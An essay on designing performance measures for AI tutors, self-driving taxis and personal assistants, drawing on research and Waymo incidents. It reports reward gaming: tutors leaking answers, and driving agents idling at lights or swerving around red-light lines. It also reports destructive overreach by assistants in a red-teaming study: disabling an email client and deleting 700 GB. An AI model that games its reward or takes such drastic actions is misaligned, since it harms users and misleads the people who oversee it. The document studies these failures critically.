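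The largest of these trials used a measure close to the Spanish tutor's. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, gave 2,383 people tests modeled on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. Between two tests on the same day, participants spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. Those with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.6 points less on average than people with human tutors, which counts as equivalent under the study's margin of about 4 points. The researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal test alone. They also had no group that practiced without a tutor, so part of the gain may have come from practice rather than tutoring.

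Motivation has had less attention. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance in math and reading. When the participants later worked without it, they gave up sooner and did worse. But Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI enjoyed the task 11% more. Enjoyment and persistence can apparently move in different directions, so a designer who wants to score motivation has to decide which one matters.

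### Paying teachers for test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a similar problem with proposals to pay human teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favor of the basic skills that tests cover. Teachers might also cheat. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

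In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. Suppose an hour spent teaching either is equally tiring. Then even a small bonus for test scores leads the teacher to put all their effort into basic skills, because an hour spent on higher-order thinking could have been spent earning the bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy some work for its own sake. For example, a teacher on a fixed wage might happily work 8 hours a day and divide them as the school asks. Suppose the value to the school is √(b × h), where b is the hours spent on basic skills and h the hours spent on thinking skills. An even split is worth √(4 × 4) = 4. A bonus might persuade the teacher to work 10 hours, all on basic skills, and the value would fall to √(10 × 0) = 0. The best contract here is a fixed wage with no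 bonus.

The two tasks don't always compete this fiercely. Let B<sub>b</sub> and B<sub>h</sub> be the value to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. Let k be the effort on thinking skills that each extra unit on basic skills displaces. If we ignore the risk that noisy test scores create for the teacher, the best bonus for a unit of effort on basic skills is:

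bonus = B<sub>b</sub> − k × B<sub>h</sub>

The bonus should equal the value of what the school gains minus the value of what it loses. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and k is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking skills, k is negative. At k = −0.5, the bonus should be 1.5, which is more than the basic skills are worth by themselves.

The other remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. For example, a school could have a program drill vocabulary and judge it by a test score, while a teacher on a fixed salary runs the conversation class.

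A close correlation between scores and learning doesn't remove the problem. An article in Education Next gives the example of schools that all spend three weeks preparing for a new test. The schools with better scores would still be the ones whose students had learned more, but every school would have wasted three weeks on activities that build few lasting skills.

The analogy with an AI tutor holds where the tasks compete for the student's time. In an hour's session, time spent on test tricks can't be spent on conversation, whether the tutor is a person or a program. Training that rewards only the score will tend to make conversation rarer whenever test tricks raise the score more than conversation does.

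The analogy fails where the economic model depends on a teacher's motives. A program needs no wage, doesn't tire and has no income at risk, so its designer only has to worry about how it uses the hour. A fixed wage has no exact counterpart either, because a reward that is the same for every conversation changes nothing in training, just as a coding model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts fail. The tutor keeps its existing habits, which can be good enough if it follows instructions well. Bastani and colleagues made GPT Tutor by telling GPT-4 how to teach, much as a school might instruct a teacher on a salary, rather than by training it on test scores.

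A tutoring company can also record every word of a lesson, whereas the school in the model can't measure a teacher's work on thinking skills at all. So the company can try to reward good teaching directly.

### A reward for good teaching

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor math in this way. A second language model played the student. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student model tried the problem several times, and the tutor received the reward r:

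r = r<sub>sol</sub> + (r<sub>ped</sub> − 1) × λ

Here r<sub>sol</sub> is the share of the student's attempts that were correct. A third language model judged whether the tutor had been helpful and whether it had given away the answer. If every judgment was favorable, r<sub>ped</sub> is 1. Otherwise r<sub>ped</sub> is 0 and the tutor loses λ, a penalty the designer chooses.

The penalty λ sets the trade-off between solving and teaching. Suppose a tutor can reveal the answer, after which the student is right 90% of the time, or give only hints, after which the student is right 60% of the time. If the judge rejects the first conversation and accepts the second, their rewards are 0.9 − λ and 0.6. Revealing the answer gets the higher reward only if λ is below 0.3. Once λ is above 1, every accepted conversation gets a higher reward than every rejected one, because r<sub>sol</sub> can't exceed 1.

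The researchers trained a tutor at each of six penalties and tested it on 500 new problems:

| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's success rate, in percentage points | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The tutor trained with λ = 1 did worse in both columns than the ones trained with 0.75 and 1.25, so a higher penalty doesn't reliably move the tutor in the intended direction. Among the other five, a tutor does better in one column only by doing worse in the other. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowers success by 5.3 points and prevents about 64 giveaways per 100 conversations, or 12 for each point lost. Raising it from 1.25 to 1.5 lowers success by 7.9 points and prevents about 10, or just over one for each point lost. Almost anyone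 who cares about teaching would accept the first tradeoff, but people could reasonably disagree about the second.

Both parts of the reward are proxies. The success rate has the same weakness as the practice score in Turkey, because the student model answers the problem it has just discussed and can copy the answer if it appears in the conversation. Without a penalty, the tutor learned to exploit this. Tutors trained with low penalties also used subtler shortcuts, such as asking "2+3=?" and leaving the student only the last step.

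Results from British students also suggest that success right after a simulated lesson is a poor guide to what real students learn. In the simulation, two versions of LearnLM raised the success rate by only 1.5 and 4.3 points, far less than any of the six tutors did. Yet the British students who used LearnLM did at least as well as those with human tutors on every outcome the researchers measured. The comparison is loose because the versions and the problems may have differed.

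Scoring the teaching goes against Russell and Norvig's advice to score what one wants achieved rather than how the agent should behave. A student who is completely stuck may need to see a full solution, which the judge would reject. Even expert judgments of teaching don't closely match how much students learn. In StudentBench, some AI tutors that ranked low for their lesson plans, practice problems and teaching style still produced gains equivalent to a human tutor's.

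### Waiting for the outcome

If the reward depended on how well the student solved new problems a month later, a tutor that gave away answers would lose points whenever this harmed learning, and the reward might not need a separate penalty for giving them away. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues agree that a delayed test of transfer would be a better measure, but it would be very hard to train on.

Their method runs eight conversations for each problem and compares the results, so one pass through their 10,000 training problems takes 80,000 conversations. A program can reset a simulated student after each conversation, but a real student who has learned something can't learn it afresh from a different tutor. The developer would need eight similar students for every problem and would have to wait a month for their results.

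Those results would also be noisy, since students forget, study elsewhere and have bad days. With about 200 students, Contractor and Reyes could only just detect an effect after a week. New models can also replace the tutors in a study before its results appear, which is one reason Northcutt and colleagues give for not measuring retention.

A developer could still use a delayed exam to choose among a few finished tutors. For instance, a school could randomly assign classes to tutors trained with penalties of 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5, then compare the classes' exam scores at the end of the year. This would take three groups of students instead of 80,000 conversations with a month's wait after each. The scores would also provide evidence of how much giving away answers harms learning, which the developer would otherwise have to guess.

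### Who should set the penalty

Suppose the trial shows that a higher penalty improves exam scores but makes homework take longer. Somebody then has to decide how much extra homework time a few more points on an exam are worth. The student, a parent, the school and the state may all give different answers.

The student has a strong claim to decide what counts as success, because they spend the time and live with the result. The claim is especially strong for an adult who is paying for the lessons. But a student who wants answers at midnight before a deadline may wish in May that the tutor had refused to give them. Students also don't always know what helps them. The Turkish students were too optimistic about both programs. The American undergraduates who had used AI estimated its effect on their test scores fairly accurately, while those who hadn't used it overestimated the effect.

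Parents can speak for a young child's long-term interests, though some will care more about grades or bedtime than about learning. A school also has to consider classmates, because a grade that one student earns by copying makes everyone's grades less informative. The state decides much of what counts as success. Turkey's education ministry sets the syllabus that Bastani and colleagues' practice problems followed, and the certificate at the end of the Taipei course counts toward college applications. But a ministry mostly sees exam results, so a penalty chosen to maximize them would neglect curiosity, for the reason Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

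Averaging everyone's answers doesn't produce a compromise. In the example with the 90% and 60% success rates, suppose the student wants a penalty of 0.1 and the school wants 1. The average is 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.3, so the tutor always gives only hints, as the school wants.

It would be fairer to let the school set the penalty for graded work, where copying affects other people, and let an older student set it for private study. Designers can also give the tutor better options than revealing or withholding the answer. Chung and colleagues told their tutor not to provide answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Under that rule, the school gets a real attempt and a student who is stuck eventually gets the solution, but somebody still has to decide how much effort is enough.

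## Taxi driving: safety, time, comfort and other people on the road

A tutor's mistakes mostly affect its student, but a taxi can injure people other than its passengers. Russell and Norvig's goals for an automated taxi take some account of these people. The taxi should reach the right destination, keep the trip short and cheap, use little fuel, obey traffic laws, avoid disturbing other drivers, keep its passengers safe and comfortable, and make a profit.

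These goals conflict. A taxi scored only on safety would never drive, so its performance measure has to allow some risk for the sake of the other goals.

Several of the goals are also hard to define on their own. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tried to define three of them in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They considered measuring progress toward the destination by the share of the route the car covers. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most people would much prefer the second taxi. The obvious penalty for breaking the law is the one the law imposes, but fines, hours in court and time in jail have no common unit. Comfort is hard to define too, because a car that brakes late can frighten its passengers even if it was always going to stop in time. Passengers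 could rate their rides, but Knox and colleagues suspect that whether people book again may be better evidence.

### The indifference point

Knox and colleagues devised a way to measure how much crash risk a reward function allows. They compare three outcomes: the car completes its trip, crashes halfway, or stays parked. If the reward function ranks parking between the other two, there is some crash rate, called the indifference point, at which driving and parking have the same expected score. Driving has the higher expected score only when the crash rate is below that point.

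Suppose a completed 10-km trip scores 100, a trip that ends in a crash scores −1,000, and parking scores 0. If q is the probability of a crash, driving and parking are equal when:

100 × (1 − q) − 1,000 × q = 0

This gives q = 1/11, so the function accepts one crash in every 11 trips. That is one crash per 110 km if the car crashes at the very end of the eleventh trip, or per 105 km if it crashes halfway, as Knox and colleagues assume. A larger penalty moves the point:

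| Score for a crash | Crash rate at the indifference point | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1 trip in 2 | 15 km |
| −1,000 | 1 trip in 11 | 105 km |
| −10,000 | 1 trip in 101 | 1,005 km |
| −10,000,000 | 1 trip in 100,001 | about 1 million km |

A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it would crash at most once every million kilometers therefore needs a crash penalty of about 10 million. Few people would guess that number from a reward of 100 for a trip.

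The indifference point doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. Even with a penalty of 1,000, the car scores highest by completing every trip safely. The low penalty matters when safety has to be traded against something else. Suppose the measure also takes off a point per minute, and the car can save two minutes by driving in a way that adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash. A crash turns a score of 100 into −1,000, so the added risk lowers the expected score by 1.1 points, while the time saved raises it by 2. With a penalty of 10 million, the same risk would lower the expected score by about 10,000 points.

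### Eight checks on 19 papers

Knox and colleagues included the indifference point in a list of eight checks, which they applied to 19 papers on training driving programs with reinforcement learning. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. Failing any of the first four checks in the table means the reward function is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

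| What to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Rewards for driving habits instead of outcomes | 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Rankings that people would reject | 7 of 9 reward functions scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance for risk | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Loopholes the car can learn to exploit | One racing program always stayed near the middle of the track |
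| Missing attributes | For example, rewarding progress but ignoring passengers' comfort |
| Attributes counted twice | For example, penalizing both collisions and repair costs |
| Adjusting the reward until the car drives well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of the 10 papers studied in detail |

Researchers rewarded habits such as staying in the middle of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. Each is usually part of good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. These rewards go against Russell and Norvig's advice to score the result one wants. Researchers use them because a car that has just begun to learn almost never reaches its destination, so a reward for arriving would give it very little to learn from.

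As a human benchmark, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. Under even the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk drivers would be acceptable. Many minor crashes are never reported to police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are, but that can hardly explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

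The researchers had a practical reason to keep their penalties low. A program that is still learning to drive crashes constantly, so with a huge penalty it may learn not to move and never get enough practice to improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a program that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Either way, the final reward function can reflect how bad people actually think a crash is.

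A penalty for delay can also make crashing score better than waiting. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner discuss an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road. If the car loses 1 point for each second of waiting and 100 points for a crash, which ends the trip, it gets a better expected score by driving into the obstacle whenever it expects to wait more than 100 seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues also found that many papers left out comfort, and that the simplest safety terms gave a slow bump the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

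### Rewards since 2025

Newer reward functions fix some of these faults. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) removed most of the rewards for driving habits. They had trained an older system, Roach, whose reward includes points for driving at the right speed. At a red light the right speed is zero, so Roach could earn points by standing still. Lights in the simulator were red for much longer than green, and Roach sometimes learned to wait through a green light to collect points at the next red one.

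Jaeger and colleagues give points only for completing the route, up to a maximum of 100. A collision ends the drive and also subtracts 1 point. Lesser faults, such as speeding, multiply the points by a factor below 1 while they last. Their system beat Roach by 42 points on a benchmark where perfect driving scores 100.

A safe arrival scores 100, so the best possible drive under this reward is also the one people would choose. But a crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and parking scores 0, so the reward fails the same check as seven of the nine older ones. A crash scores less than parking only if it happens within the first 1% of the route. Jaeger and colleagues chose the small penalty so that the car wouldn't learn early in training to stay still.

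Other rewards from 2026 also have very low indifference points. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision in simulated drives of up to 15 seconds. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, a parked car scores the same as one that crashes on half its drives and reaches its goal on the other half.

#### Multiplied safety terms

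Many recent scores multiply the safety terms together instead of adding them up. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, score each test drive this way:

score = (no at-fault collision) × (stayed on the road) × (reached the goal) × (quality of driving)

Each of the first three terms is 1 or 0. The last term is a weighted average of comfort, alignment with the lane and position within it. A smooth ride can't make up for a collision, because a 0 on any of the first three terms makes the whole score 0.

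Multiplication prevents bad trades between safety and comfort within a single drive, but not across many drives. A car that waits safely and never reaches its goal scores 0, the same as a car that crashes. Suppose one program arrives on 60% of its drives and crashes on the other 40%, while a second arrives on 55% and stops safely on the rest. If both drive equally smoothly when they arrive, the first has the higher average score. The score has no indifference point, meaning no crash rate below 100% at which driving scores the same as staying parked. Even a car that crashes on 99 drives out of 100 and arrives on the other scores more than a parked one.

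Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, train a car on a score that partly avoids this. They multiply terms for collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, then multiply the result by an average that covers progress, comfort, lane keeping and the time left before a possible collision. A car that stops safely loses credit for progress but keeps the rest. Suppose stopping scores 0.9, carrying on without a crash scores 1, and crashing scores 0. The car should then carry on unless the chance of a crash is more than 10%. Each score covers only four seconds of driving, so accepting risks close to that limit would be very dangerous.

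In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) multiply progress by factors such as speed, comfort and lane position, but penalize collisions separately. A 3.2-second stretch that includes a collision scores −5 instead, and the car gets no credit for anything afterward. The penalty is the same at any speed, so it has the fault that Abouelazm and colleagues describe. A truck trained with this reward has driven on a snow-covered test track.

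#### Weights that vary during training

Another approach is to avoid fixing the weights before training. Each simulated driver gets its own randomly chosen weights and receives them as part of its input, so one program learns many styles of driving. A designer can then pick a style by setting the weights. Distelzweig and colleagues define three:

| | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
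| Speed above which the car loses points, in meters per second | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Fixed part of the collision penalty | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight on comfort | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Time to a possible collision below which the car loses points, in seconds | 1 | 3 | 8 |

They also changed one setting at a time. Cutting the collision penalty from 3 to 0.3 raised the rate of at-fault collisions only from 3.7% to 4.9%. Removing the comfort term increased uncomfortable movements from 0.62 to 5.12 per drive. Reducing the weight on lane alignment to about a fiftieth of its original value had almost no effect, because other terms already kept the car aligned. As with the tutoring penalty, a designer can't tell from a weight alone how the program will behave.

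The flexibility can also reduce performance. In one comparison in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a program trained with varying weights reached 94.70% of its goals, compared with 99.29% for one trained with fixed weights.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026) trained cars with varying reward weights on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to drive a real one. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, which are about five seconds apart. At the most cautious setting, a collision at 10 meters per second (36 km/h) subtracts 2 points, the same as eight waypoints earn. If we ignore the smaller terms, driving still scores higher than parking as long as the car averages more than 40 seconds between such crashes.

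The reward also led the cars to break traffic laws. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and the car loses points for crossing it. Some cars avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane to get around the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others happened because the benchmark defines a violation differently from the training reward.

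The reward has no penalty for ignoring a stop sign. Adding one would require a better map, because the current map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. In most of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, no other vehicle was in the way, but 14% created a dangerous situation.

### Money, ranked rules and passenger settings

For all these rewards, someone has to choose how much a crash matters, and the researchers mostly chose whatever helped the car learn. Knox and colleagues suggest instead measuring the change in expected profit, in dollars, for everyone a trip affects, with a price assigned to outcomes that nobody buys or sells. This measure wouldn't need weights because every term would already be in the same unit.

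Governments already put a price on risks to life. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death, which is the figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2020. A taxi could use this figure to decide whether to take a faster but riskier route. If the route saves four minutes and the passenger values them at $2, it is worth taking if it adds a risk of death of no more than about 1 in 5.8 million (2 ÷ 11.6 million).

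The passenger gains the four minutes, but a pedestrian may bear the risk. People often accept small risks to themselves in return for time or money, but the pedestrian gets nothing in return and hasn't agreed to the risk. A defender of the method can reply that every measure with a finite penalty already puts a finite value on a pedestrian's life, and that stating this value in dollars at least lets outsiders see it and object. That is a good argument for publishing the dollar figure, but it doesn't justify imposing the risk on the pedestrian.

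Obeying the law is also hard to express in money. If the measure counts only the fine for running a red light, the car will run the light whenever the time saved is worth more to its passenger than the fine. Most people consider a fine a punishment for doing something wrong, not a fee for permission to do it. The designer could add the danger to other people and the cost of enforcement, but would then have to avoid counting the same danger again under collisions.

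Ranking rules by priority avoids the need to give each one a numerical weight. Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced such a ranking, called a "rulebook", in 2019. Each rule measures how badly a drive violates it. A drive that violates a high-ranked rule less is better, however badly it violates the rules below. For example, a rulebook might put avoiding people first, then avoiding other vehicles, staying in the lane, arriving on time and comfort. A car that had to cross a lane marking to avoid a cyclist would do so without calculating how much staying in the lane was worth. Regulators and the public can also read such a list and argue about its order far more easily than they could judge a set of numerical weights.

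Strict priority fails when safety is a matter of probability. Driving at 20 km/h is nearly always slightly less likely to kill somebody than driving at 30, so a car that puts avoiding people strictly first should keep slowing down until it doesn't drive at all. The usual solution is to count the top rule as satisfied whenever the chance of hitting somebody is below a set threshold, and let the lower rules decide among the options that meet it. This makes the rulebook usable, but someone has to choose the threshold. A lower threshold means slower trips, so that choice implicitly sets how much time to trade for safety.

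The order of the lower rules can cause trouble too. If staying in the lane outranks arriving on time, the taxi will wait behind a parked delivery van until the van moves. If arriving on time comes first, the taxi may leave its lane to save a second. The designer can add exceptions, such as letting the taxi leave its lane after waiting 20 seconds, but each exception makes the list longer and harder to check.

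A third approach is to let passengers choose. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) trained a simulated car to respond to requests for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or an immediate stop. The fast setting gives up to 3 points per step for speed, while the comfortable one gives half as much and penalizes sudden changes in acceleration. Both have the same penalties for collisions and running red lights. If the car can't safely do what the passenger wants, a language model explains why.

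A passenger in a hurry would be choosing risks for everybody else on the road. Braoui and colleagues respond that traffic rules and safety constraints override the passenger's request. That helps, but a fixed collision penalty matters less relative to speed when the reward for speed goes up. Suppose the car loses 300 points for a collision. In the comfortable setting, it takes 200 steps at the speed limit to gain that many points for speed, but in the fast setting, where the reward for speed is doubled, it takes only 100. To give every passenger the same standard of safety, the designer would have to double the collision penalty as well, or put a separate limit on risk.

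The stop command is a setting that leaves out other people entirely. Its reward depends only on whether the car is braking or has stopped, even though a sudden stop could cause a truck close behind to hit the car. Passenger settings work best for choices that affect only the people in the car, such as the temperature or whether to take a smoother but longer route.

### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo has given millions of people rides without a driver. According to NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, Waymo's driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was then adding about two million a week. In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, which would be a reduction of about 92%, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The comparison is Waymo's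 own, but even if the true figure were half as good, it would mean many fewer injuries.

Waymo has also had to decide how cautious its cars should be. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had made them more assertive because very passive cars disrupted traffic. A car that waits for a perfect gap delays its passengers and everyone behind it, and other drivers may take risks to get around it. More assertive driving can therefore serve several of the goals on Russell and Norvig's list, but it leaves less margin for error.

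#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In fall 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus and past its stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses by early January, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) gives a count of six in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software by November 17, and on December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which was a formality for cars that already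 had the new software. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made changes to fix the problem.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The defect affected software released from August 20 until a new version came out on November 5, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.

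This description leaves several explanations open. The cars usually responded to the bus, so they hadn't simply failed to see it. They may have wrongly concluded that the lights had stopped flashing, which would be a failure of perception. They may have planned to wait but failed to carry out the plan, which would be a failure of execution. Or they may have given too much weight to getting out of other people's way, which would be a fault in the measure. The recall report mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. If one of those features made the cars move off, somebody had given courtesy too much weight relative to waiting for children. The more assertive driving happened in the same year, but that is no evidence that it caused the cars to move off.

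*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transportation accidents, describes a later incident in Austin on the morning of January 12. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No one was hurt. Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, also passed the bus illegally during the same stop.

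The immediate failure was in perception, although a person gave the wrong answer. Driving on was reasonable after a "No", so the car's behavior isn't evidence of a fault in its performance measure. The design may also have been at fault, because a car that has already detected a possible school bus could keep waiting for better evidence than one word from a person looking at a screen. The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause.

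In November 2026, federal regulators at NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency said most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished its software fix, and it wants to know why. The query isn't a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it hasn't received a school-bus citation since March.

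#### Other failures

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off, which led to an investigation. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction zones, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

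| Failure | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|
| School buses, fall 2025 | Not clear: the cars responded to buses but moved off too soon |
| School bus in Austin, January 12, 2026 | Perception: a remote assistant gave the wrong answer |
| Child in Santa Monica, January 23, 2026 | Not clear: possibly no driver could have stopped in time |
| Construction zones, 2026 | Not clear: the cars may have missed the closures or misjudged what they meant |

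Whether the performance measure was at fault in the Santa Monica collision depends on how fast the car was going and why. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, so a careful driver would have slowed down in case a child ran out. If the car failed to detect these signs, its perception was at fault, but if it detected them and scored slowing down as not worth the delay, the fault was in the measure. Either fault could cause the same collision, and an outsider can't tell which one did without seeing how the software scored the alternatives.

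Waymo's record with school buses is compatible with its claim about injuries. A car can pass many stopped buses without hitting anybody, because usually no child steps out at that moment. These violations would therefore barely affect a measure based on injury crashes. The law requires drivers to stop every time because nobody can wait for enough injuries to find out which drivers are dangerous. This is a good reason to make an exception to Russell and Norvig's advice and score the behavior itself rather than its outcome.

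Official statistics have similar gaps. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report how often a human driver takes over, and people often use these reports to calculate miles driven per takeover. Knox and colleagues point out that if a nervous safety driver takes over often, the car scores worse on this measure, but the takeovers may prevent collisions and so improve its miles per collision. Both statistics cover only distance and one kind of bad event, and leave out most of what passengers and other people care about.

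### Whose interests count

Knox and colleagues say a driving measure should reflect the interests of passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists, residents and the wider public, among others. Even the definition of a collision can favor some of these people over others. The score that Distelzweig and colleagues use counts only collisions that are the car's fault, and when another vehicle hits the car from behind, the car is at fault only if it was changing lanes. A car that brakes hard for no reason and gets hit from behind is therefore not penalized for the collision, even if the driver behind is injured. Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist always counts as the car's fault, which protects the people most likely to be badly hurt.

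Counting everybody equally doesn't always make a car more careful. Suppose a taxi approaches a crosswalk and could wait five more seconds to be sure that a pedestrian isn't about to step out. Waiting reduces the pedestrian's risk of death by 1 in 20 million. At $11.6 million per statistical life, that is worth 58 cents. If everyone's time is worth $30 an hour, the wait costs the following:

| Who has to wait | Cost of five seconds | Should the taxi wait? |
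|---|---|---|
| The passenger | 4 cents | Yes |
| The passenger and 10 drivers behind | 46 cents | Yes |
| The passenger and 20 drivers behind | 88 cents | No |

Adding the other drivers' interests to the performance measure makes the taxi less cautious, because there are many of them and only one pedestrian. Traffic law doesn't let a driver ignore a pedestrian's right of way just because many cars are waiting behind, and most people would be shocked if it did. Each driver has a duty not to endanger the pedestrian, and small inconveniences to 20 other people don't cancel it, although someone who considers only the sum of everyone's interests might disagree.

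This suggests that different people should have different kinds of say. People outside the car can't choose its settings or get out, so the public, through its laws and regulators, should limit the risk that a taxi may impose on them. Within that limit, the passenger can choose between a faster trip and a smoother one, and the company can decide what to charge. Other drivers and the city have an interest in keeping traffic moving, and the rules can reflect it, for example by penalizing a taxi that blocks an intersection. But a taxi shouldn't exceed the limit on risk to pedestrians to keep traffic moving.

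Local conditions make a single limit hard to write. Knox and colleagues note that values and driving culture differ between regions, so the ideal might be a different reward function for each place, or one function that takes the place as an input. Conditions on a 20-mph street outside a school are different at 8 in the morning than at midnight, and local people often know this best.

In Austin, other people on the road had little influence. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off until the company could be sure its cars would obey the law. Stopping would have inconvenienced some passengers for a few hours a day to protect children who weren't Waymo's customers. Waymo believed its software fix was enough and kept its cars running.

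## Personal assistants: when the measure differs for every user

A personal assistant is a program that can read a user's email, manage their calendar, handle their files and buy things for them. Its users want far more varied things than a robotaxi's passengers, who all want to get somewhere. Suppose two users type "clear my Friday afternoon". One wants every meeting moved to next week, while the other wants to keep a client call that took a month to arrange. Because their requests are identical, a designer can't settle in advance which result deserves the higher score.

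If a company chose whatever suits most people, everyone else would get the wrong result. In 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference".

The tasks are also open-ended. A taxi can only drive, so its designer can at least work through what driving affects. An assistant with an email account, a payment card and a command line can affect almost anything its user can, from a friendship to a tax return, and every service the user connects adds to what the measure has to cover. Users can't easily list everything it should cover themselves. The MBA students who listed their objectives for choosing a program left out more than half of the ones they later called relevant.

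Most of these tasks also involve other people. For example, rescheduling a meeting changes the plans of everyone invited. An assistant also receives messages from people who aren't its user, and has to decide how much weight to give their requests.

### Following the request and missing the point

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers tried to make AI assistants go wrong. The assistants ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messages, files and other tools. Each assistant had its own email account and unrestricted use of a command line on a separate machine.

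In one case, an agent had to keep something in an email confidential but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its entire email client instead, without properly checking that the information was gone, so it may not have protected the secret. Anyone who asks an assistant to protect a secret presumably also wants working email afterward, but few people would think to say so.

Cleaning up files carries the same risk. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reports on a developer who wanted to clear digital junk from a computer. The assistant deleted 700 gigabytes. Junk here means whatever this developer no longer needs, so the amount of space freed is a poor measure of tidying, just as the amount of dirt collected is a poor measure of cleaning.

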